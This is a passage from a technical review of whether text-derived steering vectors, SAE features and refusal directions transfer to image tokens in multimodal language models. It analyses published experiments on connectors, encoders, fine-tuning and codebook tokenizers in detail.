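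Rajaram and colleagues don't report adding the same vectors to text tokens, which would have helped to interpret the failure. If the vector from "horse" to "cow" makes the model treat the word "horse" as "cow" but has no effect on a picture of a horse, the direction is specific to text, whereas if it fails on both, the vector itself is bad.

### Text vectors that improve answers about images

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took vectors from text-only language models and added them to vision-language models built on those same models. They used two sizes of PaliGemma2, which is built on Gemma 2, and Idefics3, which is built on Llama 3.1.

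Gan and colleagues' first demonstration is the closest to a test of shared directions. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added the "red" feature from a text-trained sparse autoencoder to the image tokens at layer 20. As they raised the strength, the model's most probable answer changed from yellow-orange to orange at about 50, and then to red above 75. In other examples, the answer for a green image changed to teal and then blue, and the answer for a red image changed to purple and then blue. The intermediate colours suggest that the added vector combined with the colour already in the image tokens. However, these examples are a few plain-coloured images, and Gan and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors.

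Their main experiment used vectors for whole topics, such as spatial relations or counting. For each topic they wrote 20 sentences, each with a marked word, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". The *mean-shift* vector is the average state of the marked words minus the average state of the other words in the same sentences. They also built vectors from SAE features and from linear probes. They searched for the best layer and strength on 500–600 questions from a benchmark called CV-Bench and tested the result on 150 others. With mean-shift vectors, accuracy was:

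| Model and question type | Unsteered (%) | Image tokens steered (%) | Text tokens steered (%) | Both steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, spatial | 76.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, spatial | 79.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, spatial | 73.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
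| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

Most of the improvement on spatial questions came from steering the text tokens. Steering only the image tokens changed the number of correct spatial answers by +4, −1 and +5 out of 150. Even if no correct answer had become wrong, a gain of 5 would give a p-value of about 0.06 in a two-sided sign test. The largest gain from steering image tokens with any kind of vector was 7 questions, for SAE features in Idefics3, which could well be chance too, since the experiment includes 18 such comparisons.

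Steering the question's tokens raised Idefics3's spatial accuracy by 6.7 points. Tokens in Idefics3 can attend only to earlier ones, so if the image comes before the question, the steering cannot have changed the image tokens. In that case, the vector must have changed how the model used the image or how it chose among the answers. In PaliGemma2, image tokens can attend to the question, so steering the text may also change the image tokens in later layers.

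The vectors also carry no information about the correct answer. The spatial vector represents the difference between words like "on" or "under" and other words, and the model receives the same vector whether the cup is to the left or to the right of the bowl. At best, the vector makes the model attend more to spatial relations, which could help even if "left" has different directions in text and in images. In PaliGemma2-3B, the vector for attributes such as "red" also improved answers to spatial questions, so the effect is not specific to the topic.

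Gan and colleagues then kept the chosen layer and strength and tested the vectors on five other data sets, where the mean-shift vectors raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, a gain far too large to be sampling noise. However, all three kinds of vector raised the score by at least 24 points on CLEVR and by at most 2 points on Super-CLEVR, a harder set that also tests counting. Without steering, Idefics3 scored higher on the harder set (66.5%) than on CLEVR. Something about CLEVR, such as the form of the expected answer, may have kept the unsteered model from using an ability it already had. Testing random vectors with the same search for layer and strength would show how much of the gain depends on the vector's meaning. Gan and colleagues also chose separately for each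 data set whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both, and they did not publish separate scores for these options on the five sets.

### Models that generate both text and images

Some models produce both text and images, one token at a time, with the same weights. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). They used eight contrasts, including happy/sad, young/old, clean/dirty and left/right. For each contrast they wrote 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and made 100 pairs of images, each made by editing one picture in opposite directions. The text vector is the average difference between the paired sentences' states at the last word. For the image vector, they averaged each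 image's states over all its tokens, then averaged the differences between paired images.

They added the vectors to the tokens that the model was generating, over a range of layers. A second AI model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of, say, happiness. Its choices agreed fairly well with those of human raters (Cohen's κ of 0.62). Success at many steering strengths gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well a vector steers. Zeng and colleagues then compute

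$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{area for the vector from the other modality}}{\text{area for the vector from the same modality}} .$$

In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84% for text vectors on images and 74% for image vectors on text. Averaged over all models and layers, recovery for happy/sad was 95% in both directions, while small/large reached 112% from text to images but only 32% from images to text. Left/right failed almost completely, at 8% and 1%. This may be because the method averages over all image tokens, which discards most of the information about where something is.

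Recovery can look high because the image vector it is measured against is weak. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20. But in the middle layers, the image vectors reached an area of only about 0.44, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A useless vector can also score above 0 if the judge guesses and picks the steered output by luck. The left/right scores suggest that the judge usually answers "tie" when nothing has changed, which would keep this effect small.

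UniAR also allows a direct check of the constant-offset model. After correcting for the component common to all states, the average happy sentence was over ten times as far from the average happy image as the average sad image was, so image and text states lie in separate regions. An exactly constant offset would give a cosine similarity of 1 between the image and text vectors for every contrast, while random directions would stay within about 0.03 of zero. The happy–sad vectors had a cosine of 0.47. Five of the eight contrasts had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60, and the other three were near zero. At 0.47, the text difference accounts for only 22% of the squared length of the image difference, although part of the shortfall may come from using the last word's state for text but an average over tokens for images.

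A text vector can also steer images without pointing in nearly the same direction as the image vector. In Emu3.5, the cosines between the two were close to zero for every contrast except colour, but text vectors still steered its images. Suppose a text vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.1 with the image vector. Adding it at strength 10 moves the state by 1 along the image direction and by about 9.95 perpendicular to it. The steering works if the model is insensitive to the perpendicular part. This would fit with the finding that transferred vectors needed larger strengths. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence than a high cosine for shared directions as defined earlier, though it may be enough for someone who wants to control the output.

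Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wang and Li (2026), who found that vectors from text steered images well but vectors from images had little effect on text. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has largely separate weights for understanding language and generating images. They built both kinds of vector from short text inputs and measured short answers to questions, whereas Zeng and colleagues edited real image pairs and measured free descriptions. Any of these differences could explain the asymmetry. Separate weights are a plausible cause because Kang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model of this type on one task consistently improved the other only when the two shared all of the main network and one image encoder, although that experiment concerned training rather than steering vectors. Small/large was also asymmetric in the three models with shared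 weights, so separate weights cannot be the only cause.

### Why the results might differ

The experiments have so little in common that they hardly contradict each other.

| Study and model | Source of the text vector | Where it was added | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Names of two object categories | Input image tokens, several strengths | Turn one object into another | No better than random |
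| Gan and colleagues, PaliGemma2-10B | SAE feature for a colour | Input image tokens, layer 20 (17–20 in other examples) | Change the colour named | Colour changes; no random control |
| Gan and colleagues, three models | 20 sentences on a topic | Input image tokens, best of layers 5–20 or 15–30 | Answer spatial questions | −0.7 to +3.3 points |
| Gan and colleagues, three models | The same sentences | Text tokens, same search | Answer spatial questions | +4.0 to +7.3 points |
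| Zeng and colleagues, UniAR | 100 sentence pairs | Generated image tokens, layers 16–19 of 36 | Make an image happier, cleaner and so on | 84% of the image vector's effect |

The choice of tokens explains the most about why these results differ. Gan and colleagues' clearest gains on CV-Bench come from text tokens, where text vectors would be expected to work. These gains are evidence that the language model's text directions remained usable after training on images, but they are also consistent with a failure at LLaVA-NeXT's image positions.

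Generated image tokens also differ from input image tokens. To draw "a happy chef", a model has to move the meaning of "happy" from the prompt to the positions where it is producing the image. A text vector added at those positions may imitate this information and so steer the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image tokens come before the question and can't receive information from it, so the model never has to respond to the question's text features at those positions. PaliGemma2's image tokens receive information from the question, which may help explain why the colour examples worked. If this explanation is right, text vectors should work better on LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens when training starts from the same weights but lets those tokens attend to the question.

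Object identity is probably also harder to steer than a broad attribute. Turning a lion into a backpack requires a direction specific to two of a thousand categories. A picture can become slightly happier or dirtier in many ways, and the judge in the tests of unified models only had to pick which of two outputs showed more of the attribute. Neither Gan and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tried to replace one object with another, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

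A text vector may work better on image tokens at a different layer from the one it came from, but none of these experiments tested this. LatentLens found that image tokens at the input mostly resemble text from the middle layers. If so, a text vector from layer 4 is a poor match for image tokens at layer 4, and a vector from layer 12 might work better there. Image-derived vectors steered LLaVA-NeXT best in its earlier layers, where such a mismatch would be greatest. In the unified models, text vectors steered images best in the middle layers. A researcher could test for a mismatch by taking a text vector from each layer and adding it to the image tokens at every layer.

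Differences in vector length are less likely to explain the failure in LLaVA-NeXT, since Rajaram and colleagues tried several strengths. But these differences do make it hard to apply results from one model to another. Gan and colleagues searched strengths of 10 to 60 for unit-length vectors in PaliGemma2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, because the states in Idefics3 are much shorter.

The hardest factor to judge is how much training changed the language model. Rajaram and colleagues took their text states from LLaVA-NeXT's own language model, so their vectors cannot have failed because the model had changed since the vectors were computed. Gan and colleagues took theirs from the original text models, and those vectors still worked at text positions after image training. Neither study varied the amount of training. Comparing the same text vectors in a model with a frozen language model and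 in one whose language model was then trained on images would show which directions text and images shared from the start and which they came to share through training.

### Refusal directions on harmful images

Researchers have found a direction in text models that controls whether they refuse a request. They call it the *refusal direction* and compute it as the average state on refused harmful requests minus the average state on accepted harmless ones. If it works on images, developers could use it without collecting harmful pictures.

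D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this by asking models to caption harmful and harmless images. They computed the direction $d$, scaled to length 1, from text requests alone, using the state at the last input position. They then steered the model with

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d ,$$

which pushes a state further towards refusal the more it already points that way. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this method is sensitive to a constant offset, because every image receives an extra push of $\alpha\,(c\cdot d)\,d$. That is what happened. In most layers, the models refused harmful images more often than harmless ones, but at layer 10 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 they also refused 96.4% of the harmless images. When D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma 3's states, both kinds of image pointed strongly towards refusal, whatever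 they showed.

To estimate the offset, they averaged the model's states over images of random colours and subtracted this average from every state. Such images have no harmful or harmless subject, so the method avoids the problem of unequal shares described earlier. They also made the steering strength adapt to each input. With the rest of the method unchanged, the correction had these effects on the share of images refused:

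| Model | Harmless, uncorrected (%) | Harmless, corrected (%) | Harmful, uncorrected (%) | Harmful, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 8B | 99.2 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 63.9 | 10.3 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 1.3 | 26.4 | 43.3 |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused almost everything, as in the second row of the toy example. In Gemma 3, the correction increased refusals of harmful images. The uncorrected steering may have damaged Gemma 3's answers so much that they no longer counted as refusals, since its accuracy on MMMU-Pro exam questions also fell from 26.5% to 17.2%.

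With the correction, the five models tested refused 43–79% of the harmful images and 0.6–10.3% of the harmless ones. Without steering, they refused at most 23% of the harmful ones. The request was the same for both kinds of image, so the text-derived direction must respond to something in the picture. However, these rates depend on both detection and steering. A model may caption a harmful image as usual because the image's state did not point towards refusal, or because the steering was too weak to change the answer.

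The states also come from the last input position, a text position into which the language model has moved information from the image tokens. The experiment is therefore evidence that the result of processing an image can lie along a text direction, but not that the image tokens do. Part of the offset may come from the captioning request, which differs from the text requests used to compute the direction. Running the captioning request without an image would separate its effect from the image's.

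The offset does not seem to be constant across tasks either. With the correction, which was measured on coloured squares, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of harmless images when asked for captions. But its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU's exam questions, including ones about diagrams and charts, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues attribute these drops to unnecessary refusals.

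The wording of a request can matter more than the content of the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of inputs with the same unsafe image and underlying intent, where one request was openly harmful and the other sounded benign. At a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two inputs were close together along an axis for general meaning but clearly separated along the refusal axis. A probe on the refusal axis with its threshold between the two groups would miss the benign-sounding requests.

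*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models and found that refusal depended mainly on the text of the request. Nine of the ten refused fewer than 26% of harmful images that came with a benign request. Refusal rates were higher, at 10–60%, for images containing written text, which suggests that the models' safety training applies to words even when they appear in an image.

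A model can recognise harmful content in an image and still answer, so a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that detection failed. Someone who asks what a disturbing photograph shows may have a good reason. D'Incà and colleagues cite work on text models that found harmfulness and refusal in separate subspaces. A text-trained probe for harmful content might therefore transfer to images better or worse than a refusal direction does, but none of these three studies tested this. A useful test would measure how well the probe ranks harmful images above harmless ones, and how many of each it flags at its original text threshold. Repeating the second measurement with captioning requests, ordinary questions and exam questions would show whether one correction for the offset is enough for all three.

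## Encoders, connectors and training choices that break the approximation

LLaVA-NeXT, where text directions failed on images, differs in almost every design choice from the models where they worked. Each choice can undermine a different one of the five claims, so a result from one kind of model may not hold for another.

### Connectors that discard or rearrange information

A linear connector that widens the patch vectors loses nothing if $W$ has full rank, because another matrix recovers every patch vector exactly:

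$$v=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top(p-b).$$

An MLP connector has no such guarantee. Because GELU maps strongly negative inputs to values near zero, two patches that differ only in how strongly negative some hidden pre-activations are will produce nearly identical image tokens. A resampler usually has to discard some information because it outputs fewer numbers than it receives.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much three connectors change the encoder's vectors. Their first measure lists an image's $k$ nearest neighbours in a collection before the connector, lists them again after it, and computes the share that stays the same:

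$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|N_k^{\text{before}}\cap N_k^{\text{after}}|}{k}.$$

For the second measure, they trained a network to reconstruct the patch vectors from the image tokens and recorded its error.

| | LLaVA 7B | Idefics2 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Two-layer MLP | Resampler | MLP that merges four patches |
| Size before | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 1,152 | 576 × 1,280 |
| Size after | 576 × 4,096 | 64 × 4,096 | 144 × 3,584 |
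| Neighbours kept, bird photographs (%) | 40 | 39 | 8 |
| Same species among five nearest, before → after (%) | 21.8 → 17.2 | 30.8 → 25.3 | 11.7 → 26.4 |
| Reconstruction error, COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |

On more varied photographs, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of the neighbours, and Qwen2.5-VL kept a little over 10%. With 100 neighbours and 10,000 images, chance would give 1%.

An invertible linear map can cause low nearest-neighbour overlap, which Li and colleagues treat as a loss of geometric information. Suppose three photographs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. A matrix that triples the first coordinate moves the second photograph to (3, 0), which makes the third nearest. Dividing that coordinate by three restores the original positions, and any linear probe works as well as before. Low overlap is therefore a problem for tools that compare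 distances or angles, but it isn't evidence that information can no longer be read linearly.

The bird photographs show that low overlap can even go with an improvement. Qwen2.5-VL's connector replaced 92% of the neighbours and more than doubled retrieval of the same species. In LLaVA, retrieval fell by about a fifth. (Li and colleagues put LLaVA's drop at 41.4%, which doesn't match the recall figures they list.)

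The reconstruction error is closer to a measure of lost information. Li and colleagues normalised the vectors first, and the size of the errors suggests that they averaged the error over coordinates. If so, always predicting the average patch would score about 1. LLaVA's error of 0.087 would then mean that its image tokens preserve at least 91% of the variance in the patch vectors. The reconstruction network would have recovered only 20% of the variance for Idefics2 and none for Qwen2.5-VL.

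The last two figures probably reflect the reconstruction networks more than the connectors. LLaVA's network was a small MLP, but the other two had to be transformers because their connectors change the number of tokens. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA's tokens, its error on one data set was 0.237, against 0.050 for the MLP, even though both networks had the same information. They acknowledge that they can't tell a lossy connector from a reconstruction network that failed to learn.

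Some of the lost detail seems to affect performance. In LLaVA and Idefics2, images with larger reconstruction errors got slightly worse captions, with correlations of about −0.1 and −0.2. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA's accuracy was lower when the patches containing the answer had larger errors, but higher when the other patches did. The caption result might arise because cluttered photographs are harder both to reconstruct and to describe, but a general difference in difficulty would not predict the opposite signs in the question results. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation on either task.

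Li and colleagues also fitted a rotation from the image tokens back to the encoder's vectors, and conclude from its large errors that linear alignment has fundamental limits. A rotation is a much narrower test than an unrestricted matrix, as the captioning results for CLIP showed. They do not report results for an ordinary least-squares map from image tokens to patch vectors, scored on new images. If that map did nearly as well as the small MLP on LLaVA, the two-layer connector would be close to linear on real photographs.

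A researcher can average LLaVA's tokens over the patches that show a horse, but Idefics2 uses a resampler, which produces 64 tokens that each draw on the whole image. Linear probes for the whole image still make sense with these tokens, but probes and word maps for a single region do not.

### Forcing image tokens to be mixtures of words

If distance from text were what makes image tokens hard to analyse or to use, moving them closer should help. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNVLM*, built a connector whose output is always a weighted average of the language model's word embeddings $e_j$:

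$$p=\sum_{j}\pi_j(v)\,e_j,\qquad \pi_j(v)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j \pi_j(v)=1.$$

Two matrices, with normalisation steps and a softmax, compute the weights $\pi_j$ from the patch vector. With these weights, a patch might become 0.6 × "red" + 0.4 × "car". The researchers trained four connectors with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and data, then averaged each connector's scores on nine tests of reading documents, charts and tables. They repeated the tests for two of the connectors after adding random noise to the encoder's vectors.

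| Connector | Average score | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| Resampler | 50.7 | – |
| Mixture of newly learned visual embeddings | 54.7 | – |
| Mixture of word embeddings | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Masry and colleagues credit the gain to keeping image tokens in a region that the language model can already interpret, but the tokens' length could explain much of it. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so this connector can't produce tokens 10 or 100 times as long as a word embedding. That would also help explain its resistance to noise, since noise can make an MLP's output arbitrarily long. Rescaling an MLP's output to the length of a typical word embedding would distinguish between the two explanations.

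The new connector is also large. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 3,072, its second matrix alone has about 390 million weights, which are initialized from the language model's output matrix. Masry and colleagues also trained the language model in every stage, so it could have adapted to these tokens. Their result is good evidence that the connector design works, but weaker evidence that it works because of closeness to text.

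The meaning of a word mixture does not always match the meanings of its words. In documents, the highest weights went to punctuation marks, which the connector used to represent blank paper. Masry and colleagues describe the weights as spread thinly over the vocabulary, because no word's average weight exceeded 0.0118 across 100 documents. But the averages could be this low even if each patch had all its weight on one word, as long as that word differed between patches.

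The model can get unusual content wrong. In a test of reading partly covered text, it turned "Llanengan" into "Llanongan" and "Gorden" into "Garden". These two errors were hand-picked, and the model beat the MLP version by 10 to 14 points on the test as a whole, but a connector that builds its output from the vocabulary would probably favour common words. Documents are also the easiest case, because most of their content is already text. A mixture of word embeddings might do worse on the texture of a rock or the exact angle of a joint, which the experiments did not cover.

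The design places images and text in the same region at the input by construction, which may help their directions match. But the softmax makes the map nonlinear, so the effect of a displacement depends on the starting point, as it does in attention.

### Encoders trained without language

The encoder's training can mainly undermine linear sufficiency, because a matrix can pass on only the distinctions that the encoder already represents in a usable form. The evidence on encoders trained without captions seems to conflict. In LiMBeR, the linear map from BEIT, which was trained on images alone, conveyed few animal names. LatentLens, however, found that image tokens from DINOv2, also trained on images alone, were about as interpretable as those from encoders trained on captions.

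Much of the conflict between LiMBeR and LatentLens comes from their different measures. LiMBeR's captions had to name the exact animal, while LatentLens required only one related word among five, so "fur" would count at a patch showing a panda. When Krojer and colleagues scored captions, DINOv2 also did clearly worse than SigLIP with the same language model. Both studies are therefore consistent with an encoder that passes on related content better than names.

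The encoders differ as well. BEIT was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which encourages it to learn shape and texture. DINOv2 was also trained to produce similar outputs for different crops of a photograph, which tends to group pictures of the same kind of object. DINOv2 did well in the direct regressions on captions despite being trained without labels, so linear predictability does not require language in training. LatentLens also used a three-layer connector and newer language models. Training BEIT and DINOv2 with the same connector design and language model, and scoring both names and related words, would show how much each difference matters.

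Training the encoder together with the language model may also make the encoder's output misleading. Qwen2.5-VL's vectors retrieve birds poorly before the connector and well after it, and Li and colleagues suspect that joint training is the reason. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen, and its connector made retrieval slightly worse. A researcher who examined only Qwen2.5-VL's encoder output could conclude that the model barely separates bird species, although its language model receives vectors that separate them better than LLaVA's do. These results measure retrieval by distance, however, and a linear probe might separate the species both before and after the connector.

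### What tuning the language model changes

Training the language model on images may create directions that are missing from any tool built on the original text model. These would cast doubt on the assumption that images and text share directions, and the best way to look for them is to compare the model before and after training.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B and LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on it. They took sparse autoencoders trained on the text model and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE's states for 50,000 questions about images. Each feature kept its index, so they could measure the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the continued training.

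The result depended on which tokens were used to adapt the SAEs. SAEs adapted to text tokens left only 0.5% of the variance unexplained, averaged over the layers, and their features kept nearly the same directions in every layer. SAEs adapted to image tokens left 3.7% unexplained, and many of their features changed direction substantially in the early layers but not in the later ones. A few learned directions can therefore reconstruct image tokens well, but in the early layers they are not the directions used for text.

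The connector alone can evidently produce the early mismatch, even when the language model isn't tuned. Venhoff and colleagues found the same mismatch in Gemma, whose weights were frozen. Lee and colleagues, who attached Kimi's encoder to frozen language models, also report that image tokens enter almost perpendicular to text tokens and merge with them over successive layers.

A follow-up, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), looks for changes at the text positions, where the language model combines the image with the question. It counts a feature as adapted if it activates on images and the cosine between its old and new directions is in the lowest quarter. About 5% of features met both criteria in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B.

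These percentages don't measure how much training changed the models, because there would be a lowest quarter even if every feature barely moved. Nearly half of the features never activate on images, so about 13% would qualify if turning and responding to images were unrelated. Training the SAE further on short questions could also turn some features by itself. Adapting the same SAE to the original text model's states on the same questions would measure this effect.

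The interventions are more informative. Batra and colleagues removed one feature direction $u$ at a time from the text tokens, in every layer, by replacing each state or layer output $y$ with $y-(y\cdot u)u$. For the features with the largest effects, accuracy on questions about spatial relations fell by 6 to 31 points, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing the strongest feature in PaliGemma 2, which responds to "right side of", lowered accuracy on its spatial questions by 30.6 points but did not lower it on comparable questions about other relations.

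The average drops of 10 to 15 points are somewhat inflated, because they cover features that the researchers ranked by the size of the drop. But the near-zero effect on other questions is hard to explain unless the model uses these directions for spatial relations. It is less clear whether a text-only tool would miss them. One could test this by removing each feature's *original* direction from the tuned model instead. If accuracy fell about as much, the text model's SAE would still be good enough for this purpose.

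Other evidence suggests that tuning mostly connects images to what the text model already has. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares images and texts with the same meaning across several models, and finds that tuning aligns visual features with existing text features in the middle layers. Tuning only those layers kept the performance of full tuning on vision-centred benchmarks. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar and colleagues) cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs largely transfer from a text model to its fine-tuned versions.

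These results are consistent with each other if most text directions stay the same and a minority rotate, with the largest mismatch at image positions in the early layers. In that case, a text-derived tool is most likely to work in the middle layers or at text positions, where Gan and colleagues' steering vectors helped most.

### Cross-attention and features injected at several layers

In Flamingo and Llama 3.2-Vision, the image enters through extra attention layers and not as part of the word sequence. For one attention head, with a gate $g$ that scales the result, a text state $h_t$ becomes

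$$h_t'=h_t+g\sum_i a_{ti}\,W_OW_V\,v_i .$$

The attention weight $a_{ti}$ depends on both the text and the image. If it were fixed, a displacement $d$ in patch $i$ would shift the text state by $g\,a_{ti}W_OW_Vd$, so each head would act like a linear connector with its own matrix. A single direction for "brown" in the encoder can become a different direction in every head and layer, and its strength changes with the question.

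The language model has no image positions in this design, so readability from its image tokens is undefined, and neither the logit lens nor LatentLens can be applied to them. A researcher can still probe the encoder's output or the text positions. Such models can perform well. In Masry and colleagues' comparison, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with cross-attention averaged 60.3 on the document tests after the same instruction tuning, against 62.9 for the word-mixture model built on the same language model. These scores do not measure whether the image features share directions with text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* gives a reason to doubt that they do, because image and text stayed apart in its projections when features entered separately at each layer.

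CogVLM keeps image tokens in the sequence but, according to Masry and colleagues, adds separate attention and feed-forward weights for them in every layer. A text steering vector added to an image token therefore passes through different matrices than it would if added to a text token. Even if image and text directions matched perfectly at the input, the vector might not have the same effect on the output.

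Injecting visual features at several layers, as DeepStack does, affects layer-to-layer linearity. At each layer where features enter, the state $h^{(\ell)}$ becomes $h^{(\ell)}+C_\ell(u_\ell)$, where $u_\ell$ holds features from an intermediate encoder layer and $C_\ell$ is their connector. A fit from $h^{(\ell)}$ to the new state cannot predict the part of $C_\ell(u_\ell)$ that $h^{(\ell)}$ lacks. The fit would look poor even if $C_\ell$ were a matrix, so a fair test has to include $u_\ell$ among the inputs.

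Steering has a related problem. If the input adds one unit of "red" to a token and a later entry point adds two more, changing the input from red to blue still leaves the token mostly red. Judging by the recolouring experiments, this matters much more in the original DeepStack model than in Qwen3-VL.

### Image tokens from a codebook

Chameleon and Emu3 treat images more like text. Their image tokenizer matches each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, and the language model looks up an embedding for that entry as it would for a word. Developers train the language model from scratch on image and text tokens so it can generate images as well as describe them.

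This lookup is far from linear. Suppose the codebook has entries at 0 and 1 on a line. Adding 0.2 to a patch at 0.1 changes nothing, since 0 is still the nearest entry, but adding 0.2 to a patch at 0.4 switches its token from 0 to 1. So an encoder direction has no fixed counterpart in the language model's input. Linear sufficiency doesn't apply either, because there is no frozen text model for a matrix to connect to.

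*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models built on existing language models. In Chameleon, image and text tokens were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a median cosine below 0.10. In Emu3 the cosine fell from about 0.2 to 0, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

They then looked for how image content reaches the text. For each token, they checked whether its nearest neighbours from other images belonged to the same ImageNet category. In Chameleon and Emu3, the token that marks the end of the image had the most neighbours in the same category from the early layers on, while the ordinary image tokens gradually lost category information after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the ordinary image tokens kept it.

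Serra and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the end token by blocking the text from attending either to that token or to all the other image tokens.

| Model | Blocked | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (COCO) | Captions (Flickr30k) | Animals (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Other image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
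| Emu3 8B | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Other image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Other image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For Chameleon, the end token matters more on every task than all the other image tokens together. The same is true for Emu3 on captions and animals, but on VQAv2 blocking the other image tokens did more damage, perhaps because specific questions need details that one token can't hold.

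Blocking attention can also break a model in ways unrelated to the image. LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.00 on VQAv2 without its image tokens, whereas GPT-J answered 37% of such questions correctly with no image, so the blocked model had probably stopped producing sensible answers. Serra and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by replacing the end token's state instead of hiding the token. They copied the state from a photograph of one animal, such as a camel, into the model's processing of another, such as an alligator. From about a third of the way through the layers, the copied animal became more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, while LLaVA-OneVision's answers stayed the same.

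Averaging over all image tokens, as many of the probing and steering experiments do, could therefore miss what a later layer of Chameleon uses. The end token is the better place to probe or steer for the main subject. The neighbour test is relevant to linear readability at image positions but doesn't settle it, because a linear probe can find categories that do not form tight groups.

Serra and colleagues suggest that three things together create the narrow gate: training from scratch on both kinds of data, training to generate images, and a tokenizer that captures local detail rather than meaning. Generating images is not enough by itself, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images but spread the information over many tokens. VILA-U also turns images into discrete codes, but it uses CLIP-based features and starts from Llama 2. Only two of the model families tested have the gate, so the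 experiment can't separate the remaining causes. The gate is not permanent, since after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples with the end token hidden, performance without that token came close to normal.

### Does a shared vocabulary close the gap?

To support its claim that a shared vocabulary leaves no modality gap, *Mind the Gap No More* defines the gap as the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within each modality, which removes the effect of length. For embeddings drawn at random from one distribution with width $d$, and vocabularies of sizes $V_A$ and $V_B$, the expected gap is about

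$$\sqrt{d\left(\frac1{V_A}+\frac1{V_B}\right)} .$$

This gap reaches zero only for infinitely large vocabularies. An image codebook of 8,192 entries in a model of width 4,096 would give a gap of at least $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ before any training. The proof does not show that the two averages stay close once training changes the embeddings.

In *Mind the Gap No More*, the gap between DNA sequences and text was much smaller with a shared vocabulary than with separate encoders. The shared-vocabulary model also classified diseases more accurately, at 99.3% against 88.4% for the best alternative. But the researchers trained all of its parameters and tuned one of the alternatives only through small added matrices, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

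DNA comes as discrete letters, so it is closer to text than photographs are. Chameleon and Emu3 turn images into discrete tokens too, but when Serra and colleagues clustered the tokens in these models, every cluster contained only images or only text, at every layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, which has a separate encoder, the clusters became mixed in the later layers. Separate clusters don't necessarily imply a distance between the average image and text vectors, but they rule out the seamless mixing that the DNA study reports. However, separate regions need not mean separate directions. Text vectors steered images in Emu3.5, a later model in the Emu family, although their cosines with the image vectors were mostly near zero.

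### Design choices and the claims they affect

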